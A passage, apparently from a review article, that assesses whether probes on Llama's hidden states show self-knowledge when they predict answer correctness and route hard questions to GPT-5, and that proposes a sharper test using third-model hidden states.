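| MMLU-Pro | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

The varied training data seem to have helped the probe mostly by covering the domains in the test. Adding mathematics to the training data improved its results on mathematics, including a dataset it had not seen, but it stayed close to chance on exam questions until it was trained on those too. The results in the table seem to support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that hidden states encode a shared notion of difficulty.

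The probe trained on all three sets averaged 0.655 on the unseen datasets, compared with 0.552 for a classifier using an outside text encoder. The practical gain was modest. While recovering 85% to 95% of GPT-5's advantage over Llama, the system could leave an average of 15.4% of the unseen questions to Llama, whereas choosing at random would leave about 10%.

### Do routing gains show self-knowledge?

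Most of these gains do not require a model to have special information about itself. Sending hard questions to a stronger model requires an estimate of difficulty, and most routers that choose among similar models use the question text and past results. The gap between Llama's probe and the text encoder is better evidence that a model has such information, but another large language model might have matched the probe.

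*LLM Router* (2026) uses the hidden states of an open model to predict whether other models will answer correctly, including closed models whose hidden states are unavailable. If such a router performs well, its success cannot come from the chosen model assessing its own knowledge.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that their probes have an advantage because each uses the hidden states of the model whose success it predicts. Their routing experiments do not isolate this advantage, because they compared the probes with a router based on text embeddings but not with probes on another model's hidden states. Experiments on mathematics are also unlikely to show it, since Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predicted success on MATH at least as well as the target model's own. A better test would use factual questions that equally strong models answer differently. If a router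 using each model's own hidden states chose the right model more often than one using a third model's, topic or general difficulty could not easily explain the difference.
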